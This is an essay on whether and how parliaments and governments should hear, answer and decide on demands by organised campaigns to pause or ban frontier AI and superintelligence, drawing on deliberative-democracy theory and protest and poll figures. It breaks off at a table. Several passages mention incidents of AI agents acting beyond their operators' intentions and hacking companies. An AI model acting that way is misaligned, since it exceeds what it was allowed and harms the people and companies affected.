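# How democratic institutions should engage organised opposition to frontier AI development

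## Who wants frontier AI development halted, and what can institutions do with the demand?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of that work. Since 2023 a growing number of groups have called for a halt, which can be a temporary pause, a conditional moratorium or a permanent ban. Many of them target superintelligence in particular, meaning AI that would exceed human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. The groups are organised campaigns whose members act together over time to change a decision, unlike people who answer a survey or whom officials pick by lot to sit on a panel.

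The demand for a halt reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter. It called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, *Views on AI aren't binary*, 2024). The letter was addressed to companies, but most campaigns since have turned to governments, so the demand is now a matter for parliaments, ministries and public forums. By the end of 2026 legislators in London and Washington had introduced bills to ban superintelligence, and protesters had marched to Downing Street, the British prime minister's office.

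### The campaigns

PauseAI began in 2023 and is active in more than a dozen countries. PauseAI (2024) asked governments to ban the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. It counted a system as more powerful if it had over 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), used over 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. PauseAI thinks any country can start, and that the United States above all should. But it doubts that states or companies will hold back for long while rivals carry on, so it also wants a treaty and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to approve or refuse large training runs. PauseAI (2025) replaced the GPT-4 threshold in its headline demand with "the most powerful general AI systems", a category that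 changes as the technology advances. PauseAI UK, the British branch, is relying on large numbers of citizens to create political momentum for a pause by openly calling for one.

ControlAI, another non-profit, goes to lawmakers directly. Its strategy, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, is to design concrete policies against superintelligence and then inform every relevant person in the democratic process. ControlAI reports briefing more than 300 lawmakers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. It also drafted the British bill against superintelligence that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, as Out-Law News reported in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The *Campaign Statement* it asks lawmakers to sign differs between countries. The British version, with over 100 parliamentary supporters, calls for binding regulation of the most powerful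 AI systems but does not use the word "ban". The Canadian version goes further and calls for an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence. A minister counting the colleagues who favour a ban would therefore have to check which version each of them signed.

Stop AI, formed in the United States in 2024, makes much harsher demands. It asks governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently, destroy every existing general-purpose model at or above GPT-4's level, and disband the companies that exist to build them. It would start with the threshold PauseAI used, 10²⁵ operations, and then lower it to 10¹², a ten-trillionth of that, phasing out older systems gradually to avoid what it calls infrastructure collapse. Its members use civil disobedience, including barricading company entrances, and police have arrested some of them for it. UnHerd's *Inside the AI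 resistance* (2026) contrasts this with the AI safety movement's older habit of working mostly from the inside, with laboratories and think tanks.

Pull the Plug appeared in Britain at the end of 2025. According to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, its founders are Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in film, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. The group concentrates on harms from AI products already in use. It asks the British government to fund binding citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions, and warns that it will set up its own if ministers prefer to listen to lobbyists. Extinction Rebellion itself now campaigns on AI too, and has adapted its three climate slogans: tell the truth about the risks, act now on safeguards, and decide together through forums such as citizens' assemblies. The two groups organised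 a march on Downing Street on 5 December 2026. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reported that marchers demanded state controls on AI expansion and data centre growth.

The newest large campaign in the United States is Irreplaceable. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched it in August 2026 and held a walkout across 50 cities and campuses in October, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). The organisers of a separate campaign, which grew around Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want an international treaty. The Future of Life Institute released a new statement in October 2025. This time the signatories wanted to prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey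 Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025).

### Outcomes and procedures

Opponents of frontier AI often march together and make similar-looking demands, but those demands differ in what would end the halt and who would have to act. Resistbot's *No More Blank Checks for AI*, an open letter to the US Congress, calls for both a moratorium on new AI data centres and a ban on superintelligence.

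| Demand | Who makes it | What would end or satisfy it | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause on training | PauseAI | Knowledge of how to build the systems safely, plus democratic control | Single governments first, then all of them by treaty |
| Conditional prohibition of superintelligence | Signatories of the 2025 statement, per Bloomberg Law | Broad scientific consensus on safety | Governments, on scientists' advice |
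| Permanent ban | Stop AI | Nothing | Governments, beginning with the United States |
| International prohibition | The book's campaigners; ControlAI in Canada | An agreement whose parties can check on one another | States jointly |
| Stop to new data centres | Signatories of the Resistbot letter | Safeguards on bills, environment and local consent | Congress |
| Binding citizens' assemblies | Pull the Plug | An assembly, and a government that carries out its decisions | The British government |

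PauseAI, Stop AI and the treaty campaigners want nobody to train certain systems. Pull the Plug asks for a procedure rather than a particular outcome, so in principle it would have to accept the recommendation of an assembly that heard the evidence and favoured continuing development at full speed, whereas PauseAI would not.

An institution can grant a procedure without taking a view on whether AI is dangerous. A government that funded an assembly on AI would have met the first half of Pull the Plug's demand as soon as the assembly convened, but would not yet have given PauseAI anything it wants. Offering a forum to people who want a specific outcome can make relations worse, because training continues while the forum meets and the offer looks like delay. An official who assumes that every protester wants AI stopped may make the opposite mistake and refuse a forum that would have cost little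 and committed nobody to a halt.

The petition *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, on the UK Parliament's petition site, called for a binding assembly, meaning the government would have to enact everything it recommended. Promising that in advance is a far bigger concession than holding the assembly, and a minister could reasonably agree to the assembly but refuse to be bound by it.

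Some campaigners want a halt in order to make time for a collective decision about AI development. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) called for a "pause long enough for people to decide together what we are building." This is an interim halt, which lasts while a forum or authority considers the question. The October walkout also sought a pause so that the public and Congress could set the rules. Whoever grants an interim halt has to say when it ends, and the halt would become indefinite if the forum never reported.

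Stop AI's platform calls for a new federal agency to protect Americans from AI. Its most important condition is that the agency's members believe controlling superhuman AI is impossible. The demand looks procedural, but choosing members this way would settle the agency's main question before it opened.

Coalitions combine different kinds of demands. After a joint march in London in February 2026, MLex reported demands that included binding citizens' assemblies and a global pause on frontier research (*Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt*, 2026). A government could fund the first, refuse the second and claim to have met the marchers halfway, but the groups that marched would differ on whether it had.

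### The case for a halt and the case against

Fear of extinction drives the strongest demands. In *March to Stop Superintelligence*, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies campaigners argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with something like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die, and they say this is not an exaggeration. Stop AI argues that nobody should ever build such a system because no experiment could show that it will stay safe forever. PauseAI's position requires less certainty. Joseph Miller, the director of its British branch, argued in a press release from PauseAI (2026) that if companies do not know how to make the technology safe, "then a pause is the only sensible ..." Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that current employees of leading AI firms had endorsed the bill, including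 a Google DeepMind engineer who thought "existential catastrophe" was the most likely outcome of the current path.

Others are concerned first with the power AI companies hold. Pull the Plug wants to take back control from "a handful of American tech companies", and the founders of Irreplaceable object to executives writing the rules for everyone else while AI threatens jobs and pushes up electricity bills. People with these concerns would want a halt even if superintelligence never arrived.

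The British government refuses a halt mainly because the country would miss the benefits of AI and because a national law would not reach the companies that matter. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told Parliament that AI could speed up growth, science and medicine and strengthen national security, and that Britain should not be a country that "watches the next technological revolution happen elsewhere." His statement was prompted partly by incidents in which AI agents had acted beyond their operators' intentions, so the government is not refusing because it thinks the risks are imaginary. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued on 6 December that Britain could lose access to the best models under such a law, since they come first from the United States and then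 from China. He said it was "not something any one country could pass a law for". PauseAI shares much of that premise but concludes that countries should begin and then bring in the rest by treaty.

Resistance also comes from people who are critical of the industry. According to Bristow and colleagues, critics of the 2023 letter thought it focused too much on speculative dangers and too little on harms that AI companies were already causing. Many thought there was almost no chance of uncontrollable AI in the foreseeable future. They tend to want more regulation of AI, but of a different kind.

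### Where a campaign can take its demand

A petition system lets people put a request to a parliament or government by collecting signatures, though lawmakers can refuse it however many people sign. In Britain any citizen or resident can sign a petition on Parliament's website. At 10,000 signatures the government writes a reply, and at 100,000 a committee of MPs considers the petition for debate. The European Citizens' Initiative requires a million signatures from across the European Union, after which the European Commission must state what it intends to do, though it need not propose a law. WeMove Europe, a group that campaigns on many subjects, works largely by collecting signatures across EU countries and bringing them to EU institutions.

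In a public consultation, a government or agency publishes a proposal and invites anyone to respond. Because participants select themselves, they may differ considerably from the wider public. A consultation is not a vote, but it can have limited legal force. British courts expect ministers who consult to do so while their plans are still open and to consider the responses conscientiously, and American agencies must address significant comments when they make rules. An agency that ignores a strong objection may lose in court, but it usually will not if it considers the objection and disagrees.

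In a legislative hearing, a committee of elected members chooses a subject, calls witnesses and questions them in public, so a campaign can testify only if the committee invites it. In the British system the committee then usually publishes a report with recommendations, and by convention the government replies within two months. Witnesses have no vote on the report, and the committee cannot make law on its own.

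A citizens' assembly is a group of residents selected by lot to mirror the population in characteristics such as age, sex and region. Members hear evidence over several sittings, deliberate, and make recommendations. Campaigners may appear as witnesses, but they sit as members only if selected by lot. The commissioning authority sets the question the assembly answers and the limits on what it may recommend. The assembly's conclusions are normally advisory. Ireland's assembly recommended a change to the constitutional rules on abortion in 2017, but the change required a decision of parliament and then a referendum.

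A referendum puts a question to the whole electorate. Whether the result is legally binding depends on the country and the law behind the particular vote. In Switzerland, 100,000 signatures can bring a proposed constitutional amendment to a national vote, and the result is binding. Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union was legally only advisory, though few politicians felt free to treat it that way.

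### Hearing, response and decision

Suppose PauseAI's British branch takes its demand for a pause in frontier training to a committee of MPs. The committee can give it a hearing, which means considering the campaign's case in a way that can affect what the committee does next. Members ask which training runs the pause would cover, who would inspect the data centres and what would end the pause. They put the answers on the record and can use them in their recommendations. The hearing may be full and fair even if no MP changes sides. A march past the building is not a hearing, however large it is. Nor is a session where the members have already decided what they will write, even if it is called a hearing.

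An institution goes a step further than hearing a case when it responds, by saying publicly what it will do and why. In September 2026 the Commons business committee was planning a session on trust and AI security. Narayan (2026) welcomed the plan in a letter to the committee's chair and wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration." PauseAI could not have learned from this courteous letter what ministers would do about a pause. That same month more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill. The government answered that a ban is not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Reynolds gave a reason in December, when he spoke of losing access to frontier models. A refusal with reasons is a response, but agreement on a principle may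 not be. On 30 November Burnham told senior MPs that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Most campaigners would gladly agree with that statement, but they could learn nothing from it about a pause.

A decision comes when a body with authority adopts or rejects a halt or a lesser measure. The committee in the example has no such authority. Reynolds has more, since a British government largely controls the timetable of the House of Commons, and his refusal may well settle the matter in practice. Formally, it settles only what the government will propose, and Parliament makes its own decision by voting. Sobel's bill may never reach a vote. It is a private member's bill, introduced by an MP outside the government, and such bills rarely become law because parliamentary time runs out. So campaigners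 can get a hearing and a reasoned reply, and their demand can still lapse without a recorded vote.

A complaint PauseAI made about the British government in February 2026 illustrates the difference: "there has been no new legislation, not even a consultation." Ministers could have opened a consultation without conceding anything on legislation.

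## Do organised opponents have a claim to more than a vote and the right to protest?

When PauseAI complained in February 2026 that British ministers had not even held a consultation, it assumed that they owed it one. Its members can already vote, write to their MPs, stand for Parliament and protest, and so can everyone who disagrees with them. Political theorists have long argued over whether institutions owe anything more to people who organise against their policies. Most of their arguments support a hearing and some support a reasoned response, but very few support giving a campaign any share in the decision.

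Much of the dispute concerns deliberative democracy, the theory that political decisions are legitimate when the people they affect, or their representatives, reach them by exchanging reasons as equals. On this theory, people who want to change a policy should explain their reasons to opponents, listen to their opponents' reasons and be willing to change their minds. By that standard, people who block a doorway or shout down a speaker look like bad citizens.

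### The activist and the deliberative democrat

The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young defended activists in her 2001 essay *Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy* (Portuguese translation in Young, 2014). The essay is an argument between two invented characters, a deliberative democrat and an activist. The democrat at first suspects that the activist is only a lobbyist for his own side, and an unreasonable one, because he avoids talking to people he disagrees with. The activist answers that he gains nothing personally from his cause and can justify his tactics to anyone who asks. He says he uses slogans and ridicule because argument alone seldom gets attention.

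His first reason for refusing to sit down with powerful people is that they mostly deliberate in private. When governments met in Seattle in 1999 to negotiate world trade rules, the committees worked behind closed doors while thousands of people protested outside. The deliberative democrat shares this objection, because her theory calls for publicity, accountability and the inclusion of everyone affected, and she may well join his protest.

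Even if officials open their meetings, the activist expects people with money, free time and connections to dominate. World Trade Organization officials invited campaigning groups to a meeting the day before the Seattle talks, but those who went found the agenda already fixed and spent most of their time listening to speeches. He thinks attending such a meeting would lend it legitimacy it had not earned. The deliberative democrat accepts his account of the problem but would attend anyway and press for a better process, because protest by itself does not build a fairer institution.

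The activist's next objection, which is harder to answer, is that a forum can include everybody and still have no power over what matters. Young imagines a county welfare department that has to apply a harsh federal law and invites a local anti-poverty group onto its advisory board. The group discusses the offer for some weeks and declines, because the board could choose where to put welfare offices but not how many to have, and could improve how childcare assistance was run but not decide who qualified for it. The deliberative democrat finds the refusal counterproductive, since someone will administer the law and might as well do it fairly. Young thinks this reply fails, and that the only adequate one is to create forums at a distance from current policymaking, where people can question the constraints themselves.

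The activist is uneasy even there, because people's agreement may rest on assumptions that unequal power has produced and nobody notices. Young's example is climate negotiation, where governments argue over who should cut emissions while taking for granted that a good life includes a private car and air conditioning. She thinks deliberative theory lacks the tools to detect this kind of false consensus.

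The objection about limited powers fits the AI campaigns best. A consultation on how developers should test frontier models would put PauseAI in the position of the anti-poverty group, helping to improve the rules for training runs that it thinks should not happen. The worry about hidden assumptions applies too, because O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology leaders of promoting the story that superintelligence is inevitable and only they can keep people safe from it. A forum whose members all believed that story would never discuss a halt. But activists could say of any agreement they dislike, even one reached by a well-run assembly, that the participants had absorbed the industry's way of thinking, and it is hard to see what evidence would show otherwise. Critics should therefore be able to challenge a forum's premises at the start, but the worry is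 a weak reason to dismiss its conclusions afterwards.

Young's activist speaks for people whom officials shut out, and that description fits some AI campaigns poorly. ControlAI has held hundreds of briefings for lawmakers, so its complaint would have to be about what happens in those meetings, not about a lack of access.

Levine and Nierras, in *Activists' Views of Deliberation*, define an activist as anyone working for a particular political or social result. Open-ended discussion is risky for such a person because it may lead to a different result. Young concludes that democracy needs both argument and disruption, and that people usually cannot do both at once. She does not tell activists to take the risk of discussion every time. Robertson (2001), in *Why Can't We Have It All?*, observed that Young had examined deliberative democracy mainly as a guide to how citizens should act, and less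 as a standard for criticising society. The standard is more useful to an institution. Officials cannot settle whether campaigners ought to take part, but they do control the agenda, and Young's argument supports a hearing whose agenda includes the campaign's actual demand.

### Protest within a larger system

A decade later, the opening chapter of Parkinson and Mansbridge's *Deliberative Systems* (2012), by Jane Mansbridge and seven other theorists, offered a way to ease the conflict. Earlier writers had tended to judge individual meetings by deliberative standards. The chapter argues for judging the whole system of legislatures, courts, media, campaigns and everyday conversation, in which a part that behaves badly can still improve the result. Heckling in the House of Commons, for example, is rude and one-sided, but it gives MPs a reason to look for holes in the government's case.

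"A Systemic Approach to Deliberative Democracy" holds that the system as a whole should produce well-informed decisions, mutual respect among citizens, and the inclusion of everyone on equal terms. Protest often damages respect. It can threaten people with unwelcome consequences and reduce a complicated subject to a slogan. It can also spread information that officials have overlooked and bring in people they have left out, and including more people sometimes requires accepting less civility. The paper argues that a disruptive protest helps if one can reasonably see it as voicing a minority opinion that the public has long ignored, or as adding better information, but calls this "a big if". It also warns that without such criteria a theorist could excuse any behaviour as useful to the system, and that a movement can bring in new voices and still do more harm than good by poisoning the debate.

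A march for a halt would have passed this test more easily in 2023 than at the end of 2026. By then dozens of British parliamentarians had taken up the demand, and the government had answered them. Campaigners may still have new information to offer, but it is harder for them to justify disruption by saying that nobody has heard their case. The systemic view gives institutions a reason to look into what protesters bring up but not to obey them, since Mansbridge and colleagues regard the state and its legislatures as the ultimate decision-makers.

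### When pressure is justified

In *Deliberation Before the Revolution* (2005), Archon Fung, one of the eight, had already considered how far activists may go. He argues that people who believe in deliberation may go beyond persuasion when nobody will listen to them, and that limiting themselves to persuasion would be "unilateral political disarmament". He also rejects the idea that any tactic is acceptable until society becomes fair. His model is civil disobedience, in which people who respect the law break it reluctantly and within limits.

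He proposes four principles. Fidelity means staying loyal to deliberation and to liberal society, even when that means tolerating flawed procedures and some bad decisions. Charity means treating opponents as willing to argue in good faith until they prove otherwise. Exhaustion requires activists to make reasonable efforts to persuade, and to set up a fair forum, before they turn to pressure. Proportionality ties the amount of pressure to how firmly the other side refuses to deliberate. If a forum leaves out poor people only because few of them volunteered, an activist should recruit some. If officials claim to be deliberating but will not consider certain positions, demonstrations and press attention are fair. Civil disobedience is a last resort, for cases where resistance to deliberation is deep and the injustice is substantial.

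Fung applies the principles to a sit-in at Harvard in 2001, when students and workers occupied administrative offices for 21 days to demand a minimum wage of $10.25 an hour for everyone who worked at the university. A committee of three administrators and five professors had earlier studied pay at Harvard and found it fair. The university's president, Neil Rudenstine, objected that administrators had met the students many times and that coercion had no place in a university. The students replied that they had tried every avenue, and that administrators had treated a living wage as not open to discussion.

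Both accounts could be true. Dozens of meetings do not amount to a hearing if the main demand is not open to discussion at any of them. After the sit-in, Harvard appointed a new committee of ten professors, four students, three union members and two senior administrators. The committee found that the university's wage and contracting practices fell short of its goal of being a good employer, and recommended raising the lowest wage from $10.83 to $11.30. One cannot tell how much of the difference came from the new members and how much from the national publicity. Either way, the occupation produced the better forum that recommended the raise.

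Fung concedes that the students cared mostly about pay and had not set out to improve deliberation. This matters for AI because he justifies coercion for the sake of fair deliberation. A group that had honestly tried everything milder could appeal to his argument if it blocked a ministry's entrance until ministers agreed to a public inquiry, but not if it stayed there until Parliament banned superintelligence. Where powerful people will never deliberate, Fung no longer holds activists to his special principles, but only to the ordinary ethics of political struggle, which he does not spell out.

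A weak point in Fung's argument is that activists decide for themselves when they have exhausted persuasion. Institutions can address this by having a committee hear the demand itself and the government reply with reasons. A campaign that then escalates has a much weaker case under Fung's principles, even if the government rejected the demand. His argument therefore supports giving opponents both a hearing and a response.

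### Lasting groups and panels drawn by lot

Even well-run public meetings can attract an unrepresentative group. In 1990 Oregon held 46 community meetings to find out which values should guide spending on medical care for poor residents. The facilitators did their job well, but anyone could come, and Fung reports that 70% of the 1,003 participants worked in health care or mental health. Only 9.4% had no medical insurance. The political scientist Jack Nagel suggested choosing participants at random instead.

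The basic case for selection by lot is that nobody can get a seat by being rich, organised or persistent, and the members have time to learn. In British Columbia a citizens' assembly spent many weekends over a year studying electoral systems before putting one to a referendum. The organisers screened out people with a material or pressure-group interest in the result. Mansbridge and colleagues think this gave other voters a reason to trust the members' conclusion even if those voters could not follow the technical arguments.

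Some political scientists think supporters of choosing citizens' panels by lottery misunderstand what holds a democracy together. They draw on the American philosopher John Dewey, who held that a public forms when people recognise a shared problem and act together on it. These critics say that people mostly form their political views in groups, and that democracy is a contest that never ends. In their view, the losers keep to the rules because they expect to win something later, either at an election or by bargaining. Bargaining requires organisations that last long enough to make promises and remember who broke them, whereas a panel chosen by lottery disbands after it reports.

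One of their examples is the dispute over how to allocate donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated it at first. Patients and donor families then joined, with different ideas of fairness, and it took a decade to reach an algorithm that most of those involved could accept. Another example is ISAIAH, a multi-faith organising group in Minnesota. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, its progressive Christians were furious, while many of its Muslim and rural members approved. Strangers who had met for a few weekends would probably have split, but the coalition survived because its leaders had spent years negotiating with one another. The following year it helped to pass a large package of social legislation.

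The argument is persuasive about bargaining but much less so about whose interests are represented. Lasting groups speak for people who join groups, and Oregon's meetings show how far volunteers can differ from the people a policy is meant to serve. Some lasting groups are also hostile to democracy, as in Weimar Germany, where civic associations helped the Nazis to power. The kidney case had a fairly clear set of interested parties, whereas frontier AI has no equivalent of a patient list, and most of the people it might harm or help belong to no organisation concerned with it.

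Random panels can also do damage. Mansbridge and colleagues note that citizens' juries on British health policy partly displaced existing advocacy groups, though they also helped focus the wider debate. In British Columbia, the assembly disrupted the position of the Green Party, which had campaigned for a different electoral reform.

Panels drawn by lot and organised groups are good at different jobs, and a halt to AI development would need both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a treaty that might have to last for decades. A panel drawn by lot could decide with less bias than a room of volunteers whether a halt should begin. It could not monitor compliance for twenty years or punish a government that quietly abandoned the treaty, but organised groups might. This is a reason to hear campaigns early, while officials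 are still writing the panel's question, and to answer them afterwards, but it does not show that campaigners should replace members chosen by lot.

### Grounds for a claim to be heard

Being affected by a decision supports a special hearing only for people with a particular stake in it, such as residents beside a planned data centre or workers whose jobs an AI system is about to take over. Campaigners often say that a decision will affect them, and Young's deliberative democrat accepts this as a reason for inclusion. But if campaigners are right that superintelligence threatens human extinction, everyone alive has the same stake, and a member of PauseAI has no stronger claim than anyone else. A stake shared by everyone is a reason to use elections, referendums or selection by lot, which treat everybody alike.

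Some critics go further and argue that AI companies need the public's consent. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls for democratic governance of AI while building a technology that nobody voted for. Lovely says a legitimate process would start with "deciding whether to build it in the first place". Anthropic and a non-profit once asked around 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide its Claude models. Lovely complains that such exercises ask people how they would adjust the technology but never whether it should exist. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying dangerous technologies without people's consent. The argument can hold even if the danger is uncertain. According to *An International Agreement*, many experts put the chance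 that future AI advances cause human extinction at around 10%, and few people would let a stranger take a risk of that size with their lives.

Consent is a hard standard to apply, though. If each person could veto every risk that others impose, nobody could drive a car or build a power station. A halt would also burden people who had not agreed to it, and the treaty's proponents concede that it would forgo beneficial AI capabilities and create some risk of authoritarianism. And a campaign cannot refuse consent on behalf of people who never joined it. The argument supports having a body that answers to everyone decide whether to build superintelligence. Campaigners can claim a hearing to get that question onto the agenda. The 2025 superintelligence statement partly reflects this by making "strong public buy-in", along with scientific consensus, a condition for lifting the prohibition, but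 someone would have to find a way to establish whether that buy-in exists.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that those who want to build artificial general intelligence should have to show that the risks are manageable before critics have to show that they are not. The paper does not conclude that governments should prohibit its development. If the paper is right about the burden of proof, a government that lets development continue owes its critics a response supported by evidence, and cannot simply tell them that they have failed to prove their case.

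Having information that officials lack is a more modest ground for a further claim, and probably the firmest. In 1955 Cook County Hospital in Chicago had to choose between expanding its main building and opening a second branch. Experts studied everything from parking to the placement of medical equipment and recommended the branch. Spokespeople for the city's African American community then pointed out that an integrated public branch in that area would undermine a planned campaign to integrate the private hospitals there. Mansbridge and colleagues, who retell the case, say the experts had never considered this. A group that knows something officials do not should get a hearing, whether or not it represents many people. Its claim covers only what it knows and ends once that information is on the record.

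Ballots give a mild preference and a desperate one the same weight. A person who gives up a career to campaign for a halt to AI development has shown how much it matters to them. But strong feeling can rest on a mistake, and the parents of a sick child may hope just as desperately that AI will find a cure without ever forming an organisation to say so. Intense concern is a good reason for officials to find out why people care so much, but using it to make decisions would reward whichever side put on the greater show of distress.

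### Political equality and the other objections

The philosopher Thomas Christiano bases democratic authority on public equality. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) summarises his view as requiring institutions to treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. If a minister settled AI policy in private meetings with ControlAI, a voter who favoured faster development could fairly ask why her opinion counted for less. She could ask the same about private meetings with AI companies. Lovely points out that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI sat at the same table as the G7 leaders when they met in June 2026. An official who cites equality as a reason not to meet campaigners, but still meets executives, is applying the principle to only one side.

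Organised opponents have a claim to more than a vote and the right to protest, but anyone else could make the same claim on the same terms. Political equality rules out private access at an official's discretion. It allows a public hearing that any group can get by meeting published conditions, such as gathering a set number of signatures or having evidence the committee lacks, provided that groups opposed to a halt to development can use the same route.

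Even an open hearing may favour whoever talks most. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 5,947 discussions in which AI agents represented simulated people and divided a budget among four priorities. Agents instructed to write longer messages or to cooperate less got a final budget closer to what their person wanted, as did agents that spoke later. Human committees may work differently, but the result is a reason to doubt that a text-only discussion under aliases is enough to make influence equal. The danger is greater where participants themselves decide the outcome than at a hearing, where members who are not campaigners ask the questions, limit speaking time and write the conclusions. Fear of capture is therefore a strong argument against giving campaigns votes but a weaker one against calling them as witnesses. A committee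 would need separate evidence to establish how many people a campaign speaks for.

Elected politicians have an authority that no campaign can match, because the whole electorate had the chance to vote against them and can remove them later. This is the best argument for leaving the decision on a halt with a legislature. Politicians still have to listen to opponents, however, because voters choose among parties on dozens of subjects at once, and a government that won on taxes and hospitals can hardly claim that the country approved superintelligence. A mandate also supports a duty to respond, because voters cannot judge a refusal at the next election unless they know the reasons for it.

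Finally, frontier AI is technical, and officials may prefer to rely on specialists. Some specialists support a halt, so deferring to expertise does not necessarily exclude the campaigns. Mansbridge and colleagues also doubt the common idea that citizens can choose the ends and leave the means to experts, because working on the means tends to raise new questions about the ends. A committee that asked engineers only how to make a training run safer would soon have to decide how much danger was acceptable, and engineers have no special authority over that. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) points out that people can deliberate about trade-offs only if they know roughly what the trade-offs are, and nobody knows this in advance at the frontier of AI. This is a reason not to treat any one hearing as final, whichever side it favoured. A committee that heard PauseAI in 2024 and found its fears far-fetched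 would have good reason to call it back after AI agents had begun acting beyond their operators' intentions.

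## How far do the campaigns speak for the public?

PauseAI's largest rally, on 21 November 2026, drew about 1,000 people. Two months earlier, pollsters had found that nearly two-thirds of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. Campaigners are likely to cite the poll, and their opponents the size of the crowd. Turnout shows how many people will act, while a poll estimates how many agree with a statement. Neither is good evidence of how strongly the wider public feels or what people would give up to get their way.

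### Marches and sign-ups

Estimates of the London march on 28 February 2026 vary widely, even though the crowd was small. Real Media, a British news site, put it at around a couple of hundred people. PauseAI claimed more than 300, and Transformer estimated 300 at the peak. Pull the Plug, which organised the march with PauseAI, counted 500 over the whole day, including the discussion that followed. The volunteer who wrote about it for Extinction Rebellion UK remembered marching with "thousands". A peak count leaves out people who arrive late or go home early, which could explain the gap between 300 and 500, but a march of thousands could not have been mistaken for one of 300.

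The protests have grown quickly. Only two people attended PauseAI UK's first, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023 (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). A protest in the summer of 2025 attracted a few dozen. Mills reports around 1,000 people at the November rally, which PauseAI called its largest to date, and "hundreds" at the march on Downing Street on 5 December. Neither figure is a police estimate.

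San Francisco had two protests in September: a rally on the 17th outside Dreamforce, a technology conference (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*), and a march outside OpenAI and Anthropic the next day. *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), a hostile account, called the marchers a "small but vocal contingent". Irreplaceable's October walkout covered dozens of cities, but the number of cities is weak evidence of how many people walked out in each.

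These are small numbers for a political movement. Police estimated that 110,000 to 150,000 people attended the September 2025 Unite the Kingdom rally in London, where the far-right activist Tommy Robinson spoke (Michigan Public, 2025). About 5,000 joined the counter-protest, five times as many as came to PauseAI's biggest rally.

Turnout depends heavily on organisation. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK has said that attendance follows the amount of work organisers put in, and he attributed one poor turnout in early 2025 to having been busy. In 2026 he estimated that about 20 volunteers worked behind the scenes for more than three hours a month, and that perhaps 100 people would fairly reliably come to events. A group that size can easily fail to reach people who agree with it. Many who do hear about a march will stay at home because of what political scientists call the free-rider problem, in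 which one more marcher makes no visible difference and everyone benefits if the campaign succeeds.

Joining a campaign online is much easier than marching. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days in September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and a public warning by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement against superintelligence had over 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* covered it. These figures show that interest extends well beyond the people who march, but they don't measure what share of the public agrees.

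Not everyone at the February march wanted frontier training to stop. Transformer's reporter met a group of picture-book authors and illustrators who feared that AI would replace them, one of whom had made a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". A musician wanted a licensing scheme that would authorise legitimate uses of AI. Others talked about data centres and water. Maxime Fournes, who heads PauseAI's international organisation, told the marchers that they had all reached the same conclusion, to "slow down". That may have described the mood, but a licensing scheme would not by itself stop a company from training a larger model, so counting the musician as a supporter of a pause would overstate an already small number.

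### What the polls asked

The most useful recent poll comes from the AP-NORC Center, which the Associated Press runs with NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. The Center interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. They came from a panel that NORC recruits by probability sampling, so enthusiasts could not volunteer. Of those interviewed, 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while 27% answered "about right" (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

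The margin of sampling error is 2.9 percentage points, so chance alone is very unlikely to have produced that majority. It holds in both parties, at 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The Republican majority is less certain because it rests on fewer interviews and is closer to half.

But the answers are about speed, so someone who wants stricter testing and someone who wants a permanent ban on superintelligence could both choose "too fast". Other polls have asked about proposals closer to the campaigns' demands, and their results depend on what they asked.

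| Poll | Proposition | Support |
|---|---|---|
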